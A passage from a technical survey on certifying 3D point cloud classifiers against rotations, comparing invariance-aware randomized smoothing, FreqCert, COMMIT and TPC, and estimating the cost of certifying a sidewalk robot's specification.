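
Known invariance can also strengthen certificates against changes other than rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, start from a classifier that is already invariant to rotation and smooth it with coordinate noise. They prove that the smoothed classifier keeps the invariance, because the noise has the same distribution in every direction. Suppose the ordinary certificate allows a total shift of less than $r$. The class is then also safe for every cloud $P'$ that some rotation brings within this distance of $P$:

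$$\min_{R \in \mathrm{SO}(3)} \|RP' - P\| < r.$$

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this on ModelNet40 with a version of DGCNN that averages over all PCA poses. They shifted the points of each object at random by a total of 0.1 and then rotated the object by up to 10°. The ordinary certificate failed for almost every object at 2°. The average $\|P\|$ in this test set is 19.17, so a 2° rotation alone can shift an object's points by a total of up to 0.67, far more than the certificate allows. The invariance-aware certificate succeeded about equally often at every angle.

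They also derived the strongest certificate possible given the invariance and the vote shares. It is provably stronger than the simple one, but in tests on point clouds it never certified an object that the simple one had missed.

A similar combination could make it practical to certify the sidewalk robot's specification. As with 3DCertify, exact yaw invariance would leave only the leans to certify, and smoothing with coordinate noise preserves that invariance. In the example with $\|P\| = 4.8$ and a certified shift of 0.093, each grid rotation covers all rotations within 1.1° of it, so about 300 leans would cover every direction up to 15°. With 10,000 noisy copies each, that is 3 million classifications, compared with 126 million for the much smaller range of 10° about any axis. Neither TPC nor Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this design. It would depend on the network classifying leaning,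 noisy objects accurately, and TPC's certified accuracy of 55.5% at 15° suggests that this would be difficult.

### Newer certificates and real turns

Some newer certificates cover changes other than rotation. FreqCert, from *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, certifies robustness to small shifts of individual points. It links neighbouring points into a graph and groups them by how quickly the shape varies around them. It then samples overlapping subsets from these groups, classifies each subset and takes a majority vote. The vote can tolerate shifts that affect a minority of the subsets, but a rotation affects all of them.

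The FreqCert paper also argues that smoothing can't reliably certify point clouds, because small shifts can change which points are neighbours or which ones preprocessing removes. Changed neighbours don't invalidate the certificate, because the proof allows the network to respond to a shift in any way. Preprocessing is a valid concern, since the certificate holds for the whole system only if the vote includes every step that depends on the noisy coordinates.

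Niazi and colleagues object that transformation certificates cover only transformations chosen in advance. They instead shape the noise based on the differences between similar training examples, and they test this on images. For rotation, choosing in advance is an advantage because a specification can state exactly which angles the certificate must cover.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to certifying the rotation of a real object. It uses a driving simulator to turn the car ahead about its vertical axis and records a new camera image and LiDAR scan at each angle, so the data include surfaces that come into view. The method adds separate amounts of noise to the image and the points, takes the median of the detector's outputs, and uses a grid of angles much as TPC does. It aims to certify that the detector finds the car with confidence above a threshold, usually 0.8,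 at every angle in the range. In the best case, it succeeded on all test inputs.

This result depends on an assumption, because COMMIT has no simple formula for how the data change at angles between grid points. Huang and colleagues assume that, within a small enough interval, the data never differ more than they do at its ends. They checked this empirically but did not prove it. A LiDAR beam near the edge of a car could hit the car at both ends of an interval and miss it in between, which would abruptly move a recorded point to the background. For a rotation of recorded points, TPC can calculate the largest possible movement exactly, so it doesn't need this assumption.
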